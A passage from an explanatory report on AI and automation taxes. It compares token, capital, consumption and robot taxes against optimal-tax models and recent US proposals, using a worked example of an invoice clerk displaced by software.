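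Competition could also remove the rents. If many companies sell similar AI at close to its running cost, Price and Suresh expect cheap AI goods and services to undercut existing firms, and corporate tax receipts could then fall because there would be less profit to tax. Customers would benefit from lower prices.

### Why revenue from a token tax could fade

In a survey of redistributive policies, Growiec and colleagues argue that a token tax will become irrelevant in the long run, while a tax on capital will not. In their simple model, output requires both physical capital, which includes chips and robots, and cognitive work, which people or AI software can supply. The two are complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other.

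Imagine a country with 100 chips, each of which can run one copy of a program. An extra copy of the program costs almost nothing and has nowhere to run, so it adds nothing to output. An extra chip lets another copy work. Whoever owns the chips can therefore charge a high price for them, while the program's owner has something that is plentiful. When AI can do all cognitive work, the model gives:

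AI software's share of income = constant × (cognitive work ÷ output)^θ

The exponent θ is negative because capital and cognitive work are complements. If θ is −1 and cognitive work per unit of output increases tenfold, the software's share of income falls to a tenth of what it was.

To illustrate the effect on revenue with invented figures, suppose AI software in the clerk's country at first earns 10% of a $10 million output and physical capital earns 40%. Later, output has doubled, the software's share has fallen to 1% and capital's has risen to 70%.

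| 5% tax on | Revenue at first | Revenue later |
|---|---|---|
| AI software income | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Physical capital income | $200,000 | $700,000 |

If output grew much faster than this, revenue from the software tax could rise in dollars while still shrinking relative to the economy.

The result holds in their framework even if AI never learns to do everything. As long as some essential tasks need people, those people become the scarce input, and income goes to them and to capital rather than to software. Software's share of income may rise for a while before that happens. Software ownership is even more concentrated than ownership of other capital, so in the short run a token tax with equal rebates could reduce inequality more than a capital tax.

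The argument depends on four assumptions: AI keeps improving faster than human cognitive work, people keep saving enough to build more capital, each input earns roughly what it contributes to output, and software and hardware can be taxed separately. The model differs most from the proposals on the fourth. Customers who buy tokens pay one price for the software, chips and electricity. If chips become the bottleneck, that price will include their cost, so a percentage tax on token sales would also collect some of the hardware income. The model's prediction therefore fits a tax on the software maker's margin better than it fits Casar's bill.

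The third assumption is also doubtful for AI. Growiec and colleagues expect a few companies to dominate the market because training the best models is so expensive. A company with no close rival can charge far more than its software adds at the margin, and its share of income might not shrink. Their framework omits market power, so the timing and size of any decline remain uncertain.

Capital can move abroad to avoid a capital tax, and Growiec and colleagues doubt that one country could sustain a high rate without international cooperation. They prefer to give every citizen a non-tradable stake in capital, because the payments grow automatically with the capital stock and owners have less to gain from hiding profits.

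### When the AI comes from abroad

Most countries buy their AI from foreign companies. Suppose a foreign company supplies the invoice software and charges $200,000 in fees, reducing the owners' gain from $420,000 to $220,000. A 20% tax on local profits would then raise $44,000 from that gain instead of $84,000. The clerks would lose just as much pay, but the country would have less income from which to compensate them.

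Growiec and colleagues point out that measured inequality would fall because the local owners would be less rich, but the country as a whole would have a lower income. A government that judged its compensation policy by the Gini coefficient could therefore treat the flow of profits to the foreign company as an improvement.

A tax on AI purchases can reach these fees, while a profit tax cannot. Irwin and colleagues favour collecting tax at the point of sale partly because this taxes value where customers use AI rather than where companies host it. Many governments already charge value-added tax, a percentage of the sale price, on digital services from abroad, and one critic of new AI taxes in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* would instead extend it to services it doesn't yet cover. But businesses can normally reclaim the value-added tax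 on what they buy, so it would not make the invoice software more expensive for a firm. A token tax would have to be non-refundable to raise the firm's costs.

Who ends up paying the tax depends on competition. A foreign company with no rivals may absorb part of it out of profits to keep its customers. If many companies sell AI at cost, they have no profits to absorb the tax, so local firms and their customers pay all of it.

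The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has drafted rules, called Pillar One, that would move some corporate tax from the countries where companies are registered to the countries where they sell. The rules were not in force when Bastani and Waldenström described them in 2024. They would help the clerk's country tax the supplier's profit as well as the sale.

In a country with its own AI industry, a token tax could push customers to foreign providers, as critics of a US tax say would happen there. The economist Raghuram Rajan, writing in Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*, agrees that payments to foreign providers are harder to track but thinks the problem can be solved. He suggests starting with a low rate and raising it with experience, which would give the government time to see how much of the tax base moves abroad.

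### What automation does to other taxes

A government that taxes automation may need some of the money to replace tax revenue lost to automation. Wenger (2026), in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, a brief for the research organisation RAND, estimates that over the next 15 years AI could displace 10% to 15% of the hours Americans work, with highly paid workers hit hardest. About two thirds of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labour. Price and Suresh, also at RAND, put the share at 84% for 2024 because they count all individual income and payroll taxes, including income tax on investments.

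The RAND researchers' scenarios differ in whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices. With monopoly prices, most of the lost wages become company profits. Price and Suresh calculate that corporate tax rates would then have to roughly double to match the rates on labour. Even if workers find jobs with similar pay, the disruption would harm the budget as much as a recession.

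Suppose the government in the clerk's country taxes pay at 25% and profit at 10%. Automation loses it $30,000 in tax on the clerks' pay but brings in $42,000 in tax on the owners' $420,000 gain, so the budget improves by $12,000. If output had not grown and the $120,000 had merely passed from clerks to owners, the government would have lost $30,000 and gained only $12,000. The new automation tax raises $80,000 but also reduces other revenue. It leaves the owners $140,000 poorer and the clerks $20,000 richer than they would be without it, so tax on profit falls by $14,000 and tax on pay rises by $5,000. The budget therefore improves by only $71,000 before collection costs.

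Evidence on how earlier automation affected tax revenue is mixed. In *Automation and taxation*, Hötte, Theodorakopoulos and Koutroumpis studied 19 European countries from 1995 to 2016. Before 2008, the spread of robots was associated with lower total tax revenue. The drop was clearest in taxes on capital, which lost wages alone would not explain. After 2007 the effect faded, as new jobs appeared in other industries. By their classification, labour, capital and goods each supplied about a third of tax revenue in these countries, so European budgets depend less on wages than the US federal budget does.

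ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, thinks the worry is overstated for the United States as well. It argues that the tax base would erode only if labour's share of income fell sharply for many years, and it expects most displaced workers to move to new occupations. Even if ITIF is right about the budget, displaced workers could still fare badly, as happened after the US import shock.

### Where the proposals would send the money

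Congress has not enacted any of the recent proposals for a federal AI tax, and few of them would send cash to poor households.

| Proposal (2026) | What it would tax | Who would get the money |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill, June | Half the shares of the largest AI companies, once | Everyone, about $1,000 a year |
| Casar bill, August | Tokens or AI revenue | Public and non-profit employers, to create jobs |
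| Salinas bill, August | Data-centre electricity | Housing, public lands, waste clean-up, infrastructure |
| Wyden draft, August | Data-centre operators' sales | Undecided, with priority for people whom AI harms |
| Gates proposal, August | Tokens and robots | Retraining and the safety net |
| Kelly bill, September | AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies | Worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits |

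Revenue estimates are rare. Casar's office announced the token bill without one, and Gates's proposal, as Pringle reports it, does not include a tax rate, so its revenue cannot be calculated.

The Sanders bill comes closest to a universal rebate. It would take shares in AI companies instead of taxing usage, so it would capture part of the rents and leave the price of an extra token unchanged. CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* reports that Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average market value each year. Paying $1,000 to each of 340 million people would cost $340 billion, so the fund would have to hold about $6.8 trillion of shares. The fund could not sell the shares, and Sanders expects the payments to come from dividends, which unprofitable companies rarely pay. The $1,000 therefore depends on AI companies becoming very profitable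 and distributing the profits to shareholders.

Casar would rather create jobs than send cheques, through grants to states, cities, unions and non-profit organisations for projects such as housing, child care and elder care. If each job cost $50,000, $3 billion would employ 60,000 people. Each of them would receive far more than $9, but people who can't take one of the jobs would receive nothing.

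Kelly's bill is closer to a targeted transfer. Bramwell (2026) reports in *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly's Labor-Focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* that the bill would fund higher unemployment benefits, which people receive in cash. These would do little for the clerk, who still has a job. Gates, however, wants the money to reach people like her, whose hours or wages decline, as well as those who lose their jobs.

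A government has to find such people before it can pay them. PolicyRisk, which summarises US bills, reports that Casar's bill would give the Bureau of Labor Statistics $20 million a year from 2027 to 2031 to study AI's effects on work, including lower pay and shorter hours. The results would help show how many people are in the clerk's position, but the government would still need pay records to identify them.

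## Is an automation tax a better way to pay for transfers than an ordinary tax?

The government in the clerk's country could pay its clerks by taxing income or consumption instead, leaving firms free to automate. This seems better than an automation tax, which reduces national output by $40,000 in the example. A well-known theorem supports that view, but only under a condition that real governments rarely meet.

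### Why economists usually leave machines alone

In 1971 the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved a theorem about production efficiency, which means that a country loses no output through a poor choice of inputs. Under the theorem, a government should not tax intermediate goods, the things firms use to make other things, such as steel, software and robots, if it can set a separate tax rate on every good households buy and every kind of work they sell. This holds even if all its other taxes distort people's choices.

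A tax on invoice software can help a clerk only by changing her take-home pay or the prices she faces. If the government can subsidise clerks' pay directly, it can give her the same take-home pay without the software tax, and firms will keep producing in the cheapest way. The country then avoids the output loss that the software tax would have caused, and the government can use the extra output to make somebody better off.

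With the automation tax and a payment to clerks only, each clerk ended up with $28,400, and the owners were $280,000 better off than before automation. Suppose the government instead takes about $103,500 of the owners' $420,000 gain through a profit tax that doesn't discourage automation. After losing 15% in collection, it can pay each clerk $4,400. With her $24,000 of pay, she still ends up with $28,400, but the owners are about $316,500 better off than before automation.

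The theorem applies only if the government can treat different kinds of work differently, even when two people earn the same amount. A tax office that sees only incomes cannot do that, because it doesn't know who is a clerk.

### When the tax office sees only incomes

In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) study a government in this position. Their model has routine workers, whom robots can replace, and non-routine workers, whom robots make more productive. They use "robots" for any input that has both effects, so the invoice software would count. The tax office knows what each person earns but not their hours, wage or kind of work, so everyone faces the same income tax schedule.

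Under such a schedule, well-paid people can work less and claim money meant for the poorly paid. Suppose the clerk earns $15 an hour and works 1,600 hours a year for her $24,000, while a programmer earns $60 an hour. If the government pays $20,000 to everyone who earns $24,000, the programmer can work only 400 hours and still collect the payment. A larger payment makes this more tempting, so the government has to keep the payment low.

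A robot tax makes it harder for the programmer to imitate the clerk because it raises the clerk's wage and lowers the programmer's. If the wages become $16 and $55, a clerk who works the same hours earns $25,600, and the programmer has to work 465 hours to earn as much. The government can then pay the clerk more before programmers start cutting their hours.

In the simplest version of the model, robots and routine workers are equally good at the same tasks, so a routine worker's pay equals the after-tax cost of the robot that could do the job. If software that does a clerk's work costs $24,000 a year, no firm will pay a clerk more than that. A 5% tax raises both figures to $25,200. If non-routine workers receive 48% of output, as the researchers estimate, and nobody changes their hours, the model's formulas give these results:

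| Robot tax | Routine wage | Non-routine wage | Output lost per $10,000 of untaxed non-routine pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +1% | −1.1% | $1 |
| 5% | +5% | −5.1% | $26 |
| 10% | +10% | −9.8% | $93 |

With a 5% tax, a non-routine worker who would have earned $10,000 loses about $515. Of that, $26 is waste, and the rest goes to routine workers and the government. A 10% tax wastes more than 80 times as much as a 1% tax, so a small tax wastes very little. In this model, some tax is better than none as long as firms still employ routine workers and the government wants to help them. Once robots do all the routine work, the best tax is zero because there are no routine wages left to raise.

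In the model, the robot tax is useful because it narrows the pay gap. Bill Gates made a different argument in 2017, when he proposed taxing robots to replace the tax that displaced workers used to pay. In the model, automation raises total tax revenue, so there is no overall loss to replace.

A machine tax can't help if relative pay is fixed. In 1976 Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz analysed an economy in which workers differ only in how much they produce per hour, so one skilled worker can always replace several unskilled ones and their relative pay never changes. They concluded that the government should not distort production in such an economy, even if it cannot tell which workers are skilled. In 1999 Hisahiro Naito showed that this conclusion can fail when different kinds of worker, such as clerks and programmers, are not interchangeable.

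The same reasoning counts against taxing AI that does well-paid work. If AI replaced programmers and helped clerks, a tax on it would raise programmers' pay relative to clerks' and make it easier for programmers to imitate clerks. The argument therefore supports a tax on the invoice software more strongly than a general token tax, which would also fall on AI that does well-paid work.

### How high, and for how long?

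To estimate the best tax, the researchers built a larger model and fitted it to US pay and occupations from 1987 to 2017. People in the model choose routine or non-routine work before they start their careers, and some find non-routine skills harder to learn than others do. They work for four decades without being able to switch, then spend two decades in retirement. Robots become steadily cheaper.

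In the December 2020 version of their paper, Guerreiro and colleagues put the best robot tax at 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next, 0.6% in the third and zero after that. Their August 2020 version, which began the plan in 1988 and assumed no existing tax on robots, gave about 7%, 3% and 1%. In both versions, the tax ends when the last workers who chose their occupations before the plan began have retired.

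The tax is temporary because young people can still choose which skills to learn, and fewer would learn non-routine skills if the government treated future routine workers generously. The government therefore gives more help to people already stuck in routine work than to those who enter it later. Under the best plan, 88% of people entering work in the first decade choose non-routine jobs, compared with 71% under the existing tax system.

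A government would find it hard to keep to this plan. In 2048 there would again be older routine workers who could no longer switch, and the government would want to tax robots to help them. If young people expected that, fewer of them would train. Keeping to the plan would also be harsh on anyone who cannot train, because it deliberately gives them less. In a version of the model that fixed the number of people in each occupation in advance, so that generosity could not discourage training, the best robot tax was higher and only gradually approached zero.

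These taxes are close to what the United States already charges. The researchers calculate that US taxes on income from equipment and software were equivalent to a robot tax of 3.8% before the 2017 tax reform and 1.8% after it. The tax under the best plan is therefore about three percentage points above the current rate in the first decade and below it by the third.

In the model, the best plan with a robot tax improves on the best income tax alone by as much as a 0.21% rise in everyone's consumption would. For older routine workers the robot tax is worth up to 2.2% of consumption, while older non-routine workers lose about as much. Most of the gain therefore comes from the income tax, and the robot tax adds a modest amount that mostly helps people who are too old to retrain.

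The best tax is even briefer if robots get cheaper faster. If their prices fall as quickly as computer prices did between 1995 and 2015, the best rate is 5.7% in the first decade, 0.2% in the second and zero in the third. Wages for routine work soon fall so low that there is little left to protect, and discouraging firms from using very cheap machines reduces output more. AI prices have fallen much faster than computer prices did, so if AI replaces clerks as robots do in the model, the case for taxing it could also weaken quickly.

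### Adding a lump-sum rebate

The plans above let the government design any income tax schedule it likes. In a version from January 2019, Guerreiro and colleagues also tested a simpler schedule that resembles the US tax system:

after-tax income = constant × pay^(1 − progressivity)

With their later estimate of 0.18 for progressivity, someone who earns twice as much keeps about 1.77 times as much after tax. But someone who earns nothing also receives nothing, so routine workers must keep working however low their wages fall. The government has no other way to support them, and the best robot tax can reach 30%. The researchers found that this solution does badly on both efficiency and equality.

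Guerreiro and colleagues then added a lump-sum rebate that gives every worker a minimum income, which improved both efficiency and equality. With the rebate, they found that the government should tax robots as long as automation is partial. Routine workers gradually work fewer hours until they stop altogether and the robot tax ends. These workers then live on transfers, but are better off than they would be with jobs under the existing US tax system.

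This result is the most relevant to the clerk because it combines a robot tax with a payment that doesn't depend on having a job, but all taxes fund the payment, not just the robot tax. The result depends on a limited tax system and does not appear in the summary of the 2022 article. It suggests that a rebate is a better way to support people without work than a very high robot tax, which would keep them in badly paid jobs.

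### Other estimates of the best robot tax

Two other teams found small positive taxes for similar reasons, according to Guerreiro and colleagues. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning (2018) derived a formula without building a detailed model of the economy. It needs only a few measurable quantities, which economists call sufficient statistics. Such a formula needs quantities like how much an extra robot changes pay at different points in the wage distribution. Using published estimates, they concluded that the best robot tax is positive but small. They also identified conditions under which it should fall as automation spreads.

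This approach relies on fewer assumptions about technology, but its answer depends on the quality of the estimates, and the good estimates are for robots rather than AI.

Uwe Thuemmel (2018) divided workers into three occupations: routine, non-routine manual, and non-routine cognitive, such as management and programming. He also allowed pay to differ within each occupation. In a 2023 version of his paper, the best robot tax is at most 1%.

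An automation tax may not directly help the lowest-paid manual workers. A cleaner may earn less than a clerk, and robots may do none of the cleaner's work. A tax that raises the clerk's wage then helps someone in the lower middle of the wage distribution. A government that wants to help the poorest households would still need to give the cleaner a payment, however it raised the money.

### Would a consumption tax do better?

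A consumption tax has a broad base and doesn't change the cost of a machine relative to a worker. *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (Nakatani and Miyamoto, 2026) compares it with three other taxes in a model of the US economy.

In their model, 1% of people own all the capital and the rest are skilled or unskilled workers, who spend everything they receive. Automation capital, meaning robots and AI, competes with unskilled workers and becomes 50% more productive. The researchers then changed one tax rate at a time, keeping an existing universal payment fixed and giving any extra revenue to unskilled workers.

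They measured the welfare effect on each group as the percentage change in consumption that would be equally good or bad for its members. Then they averaged these effects, weighting each group by its population, and looked for the tax rate with the highest average. They published one version in April 2026 and another in July.

| Tax on | Current rate | Best rate, April | Average gain, April | Best rate, July | Average gain, July |
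|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation capital | 0% | 0% | none | 0% | none |
| Capital income | 2.2% | 0% | 0.13% | 3.6% | 0.01% |
| Unskilled workers' pay | 18.4% | 12.2% | 0.16% | 14.3% | 0.27% |
| Consumption | 5.3% to 5.5% | 3.8% | 0.33% | 66.8% | 9.19% |

In both versions, having no tax on automation capital is best on average, because the tax reduces investment and so makes the economy smaller in the long run. A low tax would still be better for the poor, since unskilled workers gain from it in both versions, but skilled workers and owners lose more than unskilled workers gain.

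Cutting the tax on unskilled workers' pay also raises average welfare but makes unskilled workers worse off. Nakatani and Miyamoto attribute that loss to longer working hours. But people in the model choose their own hours, so extra work alone should not leave them worse off. A more likely reason is that the tax cut uses up the money for unskilled workers' transfers.

#### Why the April and July versions disagree

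In the April version of their paper, Nakatani and Miyamoto found that the best policy was to cut the consumption tax until no money was left for the extra payments to unskilled workers. Skilled workers and owners gained, but unskilled workers lost. In the July version, the best policy was to raise the tax to 66.8% and give the revenue to unskilled workers, with these payments making up 57.5% of their income. The July version also changes how the model treats profits from market power, but that does not obviously explain such a large reversal.

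The July direction is easier to reconcile with their measure of welfare. In an example economy, 55 unskilled workers each consume $20,000 a year, 44 skilled workers each consume $33,000 and one owner consumes $1 million. An extra 1% tax on consumption raises about $35,500, enough to give each unskilled worker $646. After paying $200 of the tax, each is $446, or 2.2%, better off, while everyone else loses 1%. The average gain is about 0.8%, before anyone changes how much they work. A cut in the tax would do the reverse.

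In the July version, the best consumption tax is already 63% before automation capital becomes more productive. The increase in productivity raises it by only 3.8 percentage points, to 66.8%. The result therefore mostly supports redistributing much more in general.

The consumption tax also reduces output by 20.5%. Raising it from 5.5% to 66.8% cuts what an hour's pay buys by about 37%. Hours in the model vary with the square root of that buying power, so people work about a fifth less. The tax distorts the choice between work and free time, though not the choice between a clerk and a machine. Nakatani and Miyamoto warn that the high rate is not a policy recommendation.

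These doubts don't change the broad lesson that, when the government can pay unskilled workers directly, a tax with a broad base can raise far more for them than a robot tax can. But neither version found a tax change that benefited everyone. In April, Nakatani and Miyamoto also tried changing two taxes together, and every combination left somebody worse off.

#### How easily machines replace workers

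The best robot tax depends heavily on how easily firms can replace workers with machines, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 1.9, the main value in this model, means that when machines become 1% cheaper relative to unskilled workers, firms use about 1.9% more machines per unskilled worker. In the July version, the best robot tax is zero at an elasticity of 1.9 but rises towards 10% at an elasticity of 20. A tax on machines raises wages much more when machines and workers are nearly interchangeable.

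Estimates of the elasticity for robots are much closer to 1.9 than to 20. Nakatani and Miyamoto cite a study of Japan that found an average of about 2 across occupations, with values up to 3 in factory work and moving materials. There is no comparable estimate for clerks and language models. Software may replace a clerk almost perfectly at reading invoices but poorly at phoning a supplier about a missing payment, so the elasticity for her whole job could be low even if it is high for one task.

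This helps to explain why Guerreiro and colleagues found a positive tax. Their estimates imply the extreme case, in which robots and routine workers are perfect substitutes. Another difference is that the government in Nakatani and Miyamoto's model can identify unskilled workers and pay them directly, so it has less need to help them through their wages. Nakatani and Miyamoto also compare only steady states, so they cannot detect a tax that is useful for three decades and then disappears. In the long run, Guerreiro and colleagues also recommend no robot tax.

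### What workers would vote for

In *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, Atolia, Holland and Kreamer (2024) model taxes chosen by majority vote rather than to maximise average welfare. Workers are the majority, so they vote for the taxes that suit them, while entrepreneurs own all the capital. The government can tax pay and capital income, and it can make equal payments to workers but not to entrepreneurs, which the researchers call a partial universal basic income.

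In the long run, workers choose to tax capital more heavily than pay. The tax rate on pay equals the government's share of national output, and the rate on capital is higher:

capital tax rate = government's share of output + workers' impatience ÷ return on capital

Suppose the government uses 20% of output, workers discount future consumption at 5% a year (their impatience), and capital returns 16.25% before tax and depreciation. The tax on wages is then 20% and the tax on capital about 51%. The extra 31 percentage points raise revenue worth 5% of the capital stock each year, all of which goes to workers. Workers don't vote for higher taxes because entrepreneurs would then invest less and wages would fall.

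These long-run rates do not depend on technology, so a wave of automation does not change them. Payments still grow, because automation leads to more capital. During the wave, however, workers vote for lower capital taxes and accept lower payments for a time. Capital then builds up faster, which later raises both wages and payments.

Compared with keeping tax rates fixed, this policy is worth a 21.6% rise in consumption to entrepreneurs but only 0.7% to workers. Entrepreneurs gain because they pay less tax. Workers gain little because they give up payments now for higher income later, and the two nearly cancel out. A 55-year-old clerk with $1,000 in the bank might well vote against the policy, since she would lose the payments when she needs them most and may retire before wages recover.

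Atolia and colleagues also let the government tax robots at a different rate from other capital, but it chose the same rate for both. This is because every worker in their model receives the payment and can move freely between tasks. When machines take over one task, workers move to another at the same wage, so no separate group needs protection. Real workers don't move so easily, as the US import shock showed.

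### Which tax leaves the clerk better off?

If nobody changes their hours and collection costs are the same, the government could raise the same $80,000 with a consumption tax of about 0.8%. Firms would then automate fully, so the clerk's pay would stay at $24,000.

| | Automation tax | Consumption tax raising the same amount |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk's income after tax, equal payment | $25,680 | $24,490 |
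| Clerk's income after tax, payment to clerks only | $28,400 | $27,190 |
| National output | $10,260,000 | $10,300,000 |

With the same transfer, the clerk is about $1,200 better off under the automation tax, even though an ordinary tax leaves the country richer. Most of the difference is the extra $1,000 that firms pay her, and the rest is her share of the consumption tax.

The consumption tax has to fund a larger transfer to match the automation tax. If only clerks receive the money, raising about $111,000 instead of $80,000 would bring each of them to $28,400. If everyone receives an equal payment, the government has to raise about $283,000 to bring each clerk to $25,680, because most of the money goes to people who lost nothing. The true amounts would be higher because a consumption tax also discourages work.

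A broad tax is better for poor households than an automation tax when the government can identify the people who need help and will actually pay them more. It is also better for poor people whose jobs machines do not threaten, such as cleaners, because an automation tax does little for their wages. When AI replaces well-paid workers, taxing it may even widen the pay gap.

An automation tax has an advantage when the government cannot find the people who have lost pay, or will make only small, equal payments. It works best when machines compete closely with low-paid workers who are too old to retrain, and firms still employ many of these workers. The tax then raises their pay through their employers, without an application or a means test. Guerreiro and colleagues' results suggest that the tax should be low and end within a few decades, and that an income tax should do most of the redistribution.

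These comparisons assume that firms automate only when machines are cheaper for the country as a whole. If firms automate more than that, some of the $40,000 of output that the automation tax appears to cost would not be a loss.

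## Do firms automate too much, and does handing out cash change that?

Guerreiro and colleagues accept a little lost output from a robot tax in return for a fairer distribution. Other economists argue that firms automate too much even if efficiency is the only goal, either because displaced workers cannot borrow or because firms lay off each other's customers. If they are right, a moderate tax could improve the economy as well as raise money.

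### Workers who cannot borrow

People who lose work to a machine often see their pay fall and then partly recover as they move into other jobs. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) shows why the timing matters. Suppose a displaced clerk could retrain and earn $29,000 in four years. She would like to borrow against that pay now, but few banks lend against a job she doesn't have yet, so she cuts her spending when she is poorest.

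A firm in the model uses the market interest rate to compare output now with output later. At 5%, it will give up $1,000 of output this year for anything over $1,050 next year. People with savings would accept the same trade. The clerk, who is short of cash, might want $1,300 next year to give up $1,000 now.

Automation forces that kind of trade on her by lowering her pay while she is stuck reading invoices and raising pay in the jobs she may move to later, which become more valuable when invoices are cheap to process. Firms ignore how badly she needs the money now, so they automate too early. A tax that slows automation raises her pay in the years when she needs it most. Once everyone who is going to move has moved, nobody needs to borrow and the tax has no further purpose.

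Beraja and Zorzi prove that a government could use a tax on automation to make displaced workers better off without hurting anyone else. The government would also have to slow the flow of people into other occupations, to keep up the pay of those who already work there.

#### What transfers would change

The argument depends on displaced workers being short of cash. If the government paid them enough in the early years that none needed to borrow, firms would automate at the efficient speed and the tax would not improve efficiency.

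Beraja and Zorzi doubt that governments can target payments to displaced workers, because they would need to know who had been displaced and how much each person needed. A government could instead borrow money and pay everyone the same amount. But the payment would have to be large enough that nobody ran short of money, and the taxes to repay the debt could leave the same workers short later. Smaller transfers weaken the case for taxing automation but don't eliminate it.

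The calibrated model already includes a progressive income tax and unemployment benefits worth 40% of former pay. It matches the US economy from 1980, when 56% of workers had routine jobs, and about a third of its workers have almost no savings. Automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years without a tax and in 22 years under the best tax. That tax applies to new automation. It starts at about 5%, rises to about 6.5% over a decade and is close to zero by year 25.

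| Group | Effect of the tax, as an equivalent change in consumption |
|---|---|
| Workers in automated occupations | +0.80% |
| Workers in other occupations | −0.19% |
| Later generations | −0.08% |
| Society as a whole | +0.20% |

Some people lose because the calibrated policy uses only the tax. The government in this calculation has no preference for redistribution, so the 0.20% is an efficiency gain. The size of the gain is much less certain than its direction. In a 2022 draft, Beraja and Zorzi put it at 4%, twenty times the published figure.

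In this model, the government returns the tax revenue to the firms, so displaced workers gain only through higher pay. To make them equally well off with wage supplements instead, the government would have to give each an average of $19,116 in present value, when average earnings are $65,000. The supplements would cost about $1.1 trillion, and taxing other workers would leave $923 billion unfunded. The 2022 budget for Trade Adjustment Assistance, if it continued every year, would be worth only $27.6 billion.

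Beraja and Zorzi take this as a sign that the gains from slower automation would be costly to replicate. But most of the $1.1 trillion would go to workers as income, so the country as a whole would lose only what it cost to raise and distribute the money. The comparison therefore shows that the tax costs the government less than supplements do, but not that supplements waste more.

The argument fits workers much better when they can't borrow easily. Beraja and Zorzi note that AI that handles language tends to affect skilled, better-paid people, who have easier access to credit. The clerk, with $1,000 in the bank, is closer to the factory workers and cashiers they have in mind.

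### Firms that lay off each other's customers

Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas make a different argument in *The AI Layoff Trap*. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving on pay, but the worker then spends less, and most of that lost spending would have gone to other firms. Because each firm loses only a small part of the sales that its layoffs take from the industry, it keeps automating even when it knows that firms are collectively automating too much.

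Their model describes one industry with these quantities:

- N is the number of firms, which are all alike.
- α is the share of its tasks that a firm automates.
- w is the pay for a task, c is the cost of having AI do it, and s = w − c is the saving.
- λ is the share of their income that workers spend on the industry's products.
- η is the share of lost pay that displaced workers recover, through new jobs or payments.
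- k is the friction, which makes each further task harder to automate. Fitting AI to the next task costs k × α.

A worker who loses a task loses w, recovers ηw and would have spent a share λ of the rest in the industry. The spending lost per automated task is therefore:

ℓ = λ × (1 − η) × w

A firm's sales fall by only ℓ/N when it automates one more task, because customers spread their spending over all N firms. It keeps automating until the saving on the next task equals the friction plus its own lost sales, so s = kα + ℓ/N. If all the firms decided together, they would count the whole of the lost spending, so s = kα + ℓ. Solving each equation for α gives:

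chosen rate = (s − ℓ/N) ÷ k

cooperative rate = (s − ℓ) ÷ k

gap = ℓ × (1 − 1/N) ÷ k

A firm with no rivals would lose all the spending itself, so the gap would be zero. The gap grows with the number of firms, so in the model automation is most excessive in fragmented industries, not in those that a few large companies dominate.

#### A worked example

Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate the model with seven firms and pay of 1 per task. AI does a task for 0.30, saving 0.70. Workers spend half their income in the industry and recover 30% of lost pay, and the friction k is 1. Each automated task therefore reduces spending in the industry by 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35, and each firm bears a seventh of that, or 0.05. Firms automate 0.70 − 0.05 = 65% of tasks, while the cooperative rate is 0.70 − 0.35 = 35%.

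| | No automation | Cooperative rate | Rate firms choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks automated | 0% | 35% | 65% |
| Change in profit per task | 0 | +0.061 | +0.016 |
| Workers' income per task | 1.00 | 0.755 | 0.545 |

Firms gain from automation at both 35% and 65%, but at 65% they make only about a quarter of the profit they could have made. Workers are also much worse off at 65% than at 35%.

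The firms can't fix this with an informal agreement, because each does best by automating 65% whatever the others do. If all seven cut automation from 65% to 35%, each would gain 0.045 per task. But a firm that cut back alone would lose 0.045, because it would give up savings while its rivals' layoffs kept shrinking its sales.

Workers still lose at the cooperative rate, because that rate maximises only profits. By the model's formula, a government that gave workers' income at least a third of the weight in its decisions, and profits the rest, would allow no automation in this example.

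### What the corrective tax would pay

A corrective tax charges a firm for the harm it does to others and would otherwise ignore. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. Here each firm already bears 1/N of the lost spending, so the tax per automated task is the rest:

corrective tax = ℓ × (1 − 1/N)

In the example, the tax is 0.35 × 6/7 = 0.30, which reduces the saving on each task from 0.70 to 0.40. After also accounting for its own lost sales of 0.05, the firm automates 35% of its tasks. The tax raises revenue because firms still pay 0.30 on each task they automate.

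Returning the money to the firms would restore their profits to the cooperative level but give displaced workers none of it. Falk and Tsoukalas consider it more natural to pay the workers. The figures that follow for how much of the loss this would cover are this report's own calculations from their formulas.

A displaced worker who has lost 1 and recovered 0.30 is still missing 0.70, and a payment of 0.30 covers 43% of that. But the payment also raises η, the share of lost income that is replaced, from 30% to 60%, which reduces the spending that each automated task destroys to 0.20. Firms acting together would then want to automate 50% of tasks, but the old tax holds them to about 37%, so it is now too high.

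The government can make the tax and the payment consistent by resetting the tax to 0.21 per task. With that payment, workers recover 51% of their lost pay, and lost spending falls to 0.245, six sevenths of which is again 0.21. Firms automate 45.5% of tasks, and the payment covers 30% of the pay that workers did not recover elsewhere. Someone who lost $10,000 and recovered $3,000 elsewhere would receive $2,100, leaving her $4,900 short.

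The share of missing pay that the payment covers does not depend on the wage. Before the reset, that share is x = λ × (1 − 1/N), and afterwards it is x ÷ (1 + x). Even if workers spent all their income in the industry and it had thousands of firms, the corrective tax would therefore cover less than half of their unreplaced loss. Full compensation would need other money, or a tax higher than the one that corrects firms' choices.

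Severance pay would have the same effect as the reset tax, more directly. If the law made firms pay displaced workers 0.21 per automated task, firms' costs and workers' incomes would be the same as under the tax. Both policies require someone to establish which tasks AI took over. Falk and Tsoukalas think a tax authority could estimate this from payroll records, purchases and audits, which a rival firm could not inspect.

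The tax also depends on what displaced workers earn afterwards. If they found better-paid jobs, η would exceed 100%, each layoff would increase spending, and firms would automate too little. The formula would then give a subsidy instead of a tax. Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely to happen soon, because displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.

### Why a basic income doesn't slow automation in this model

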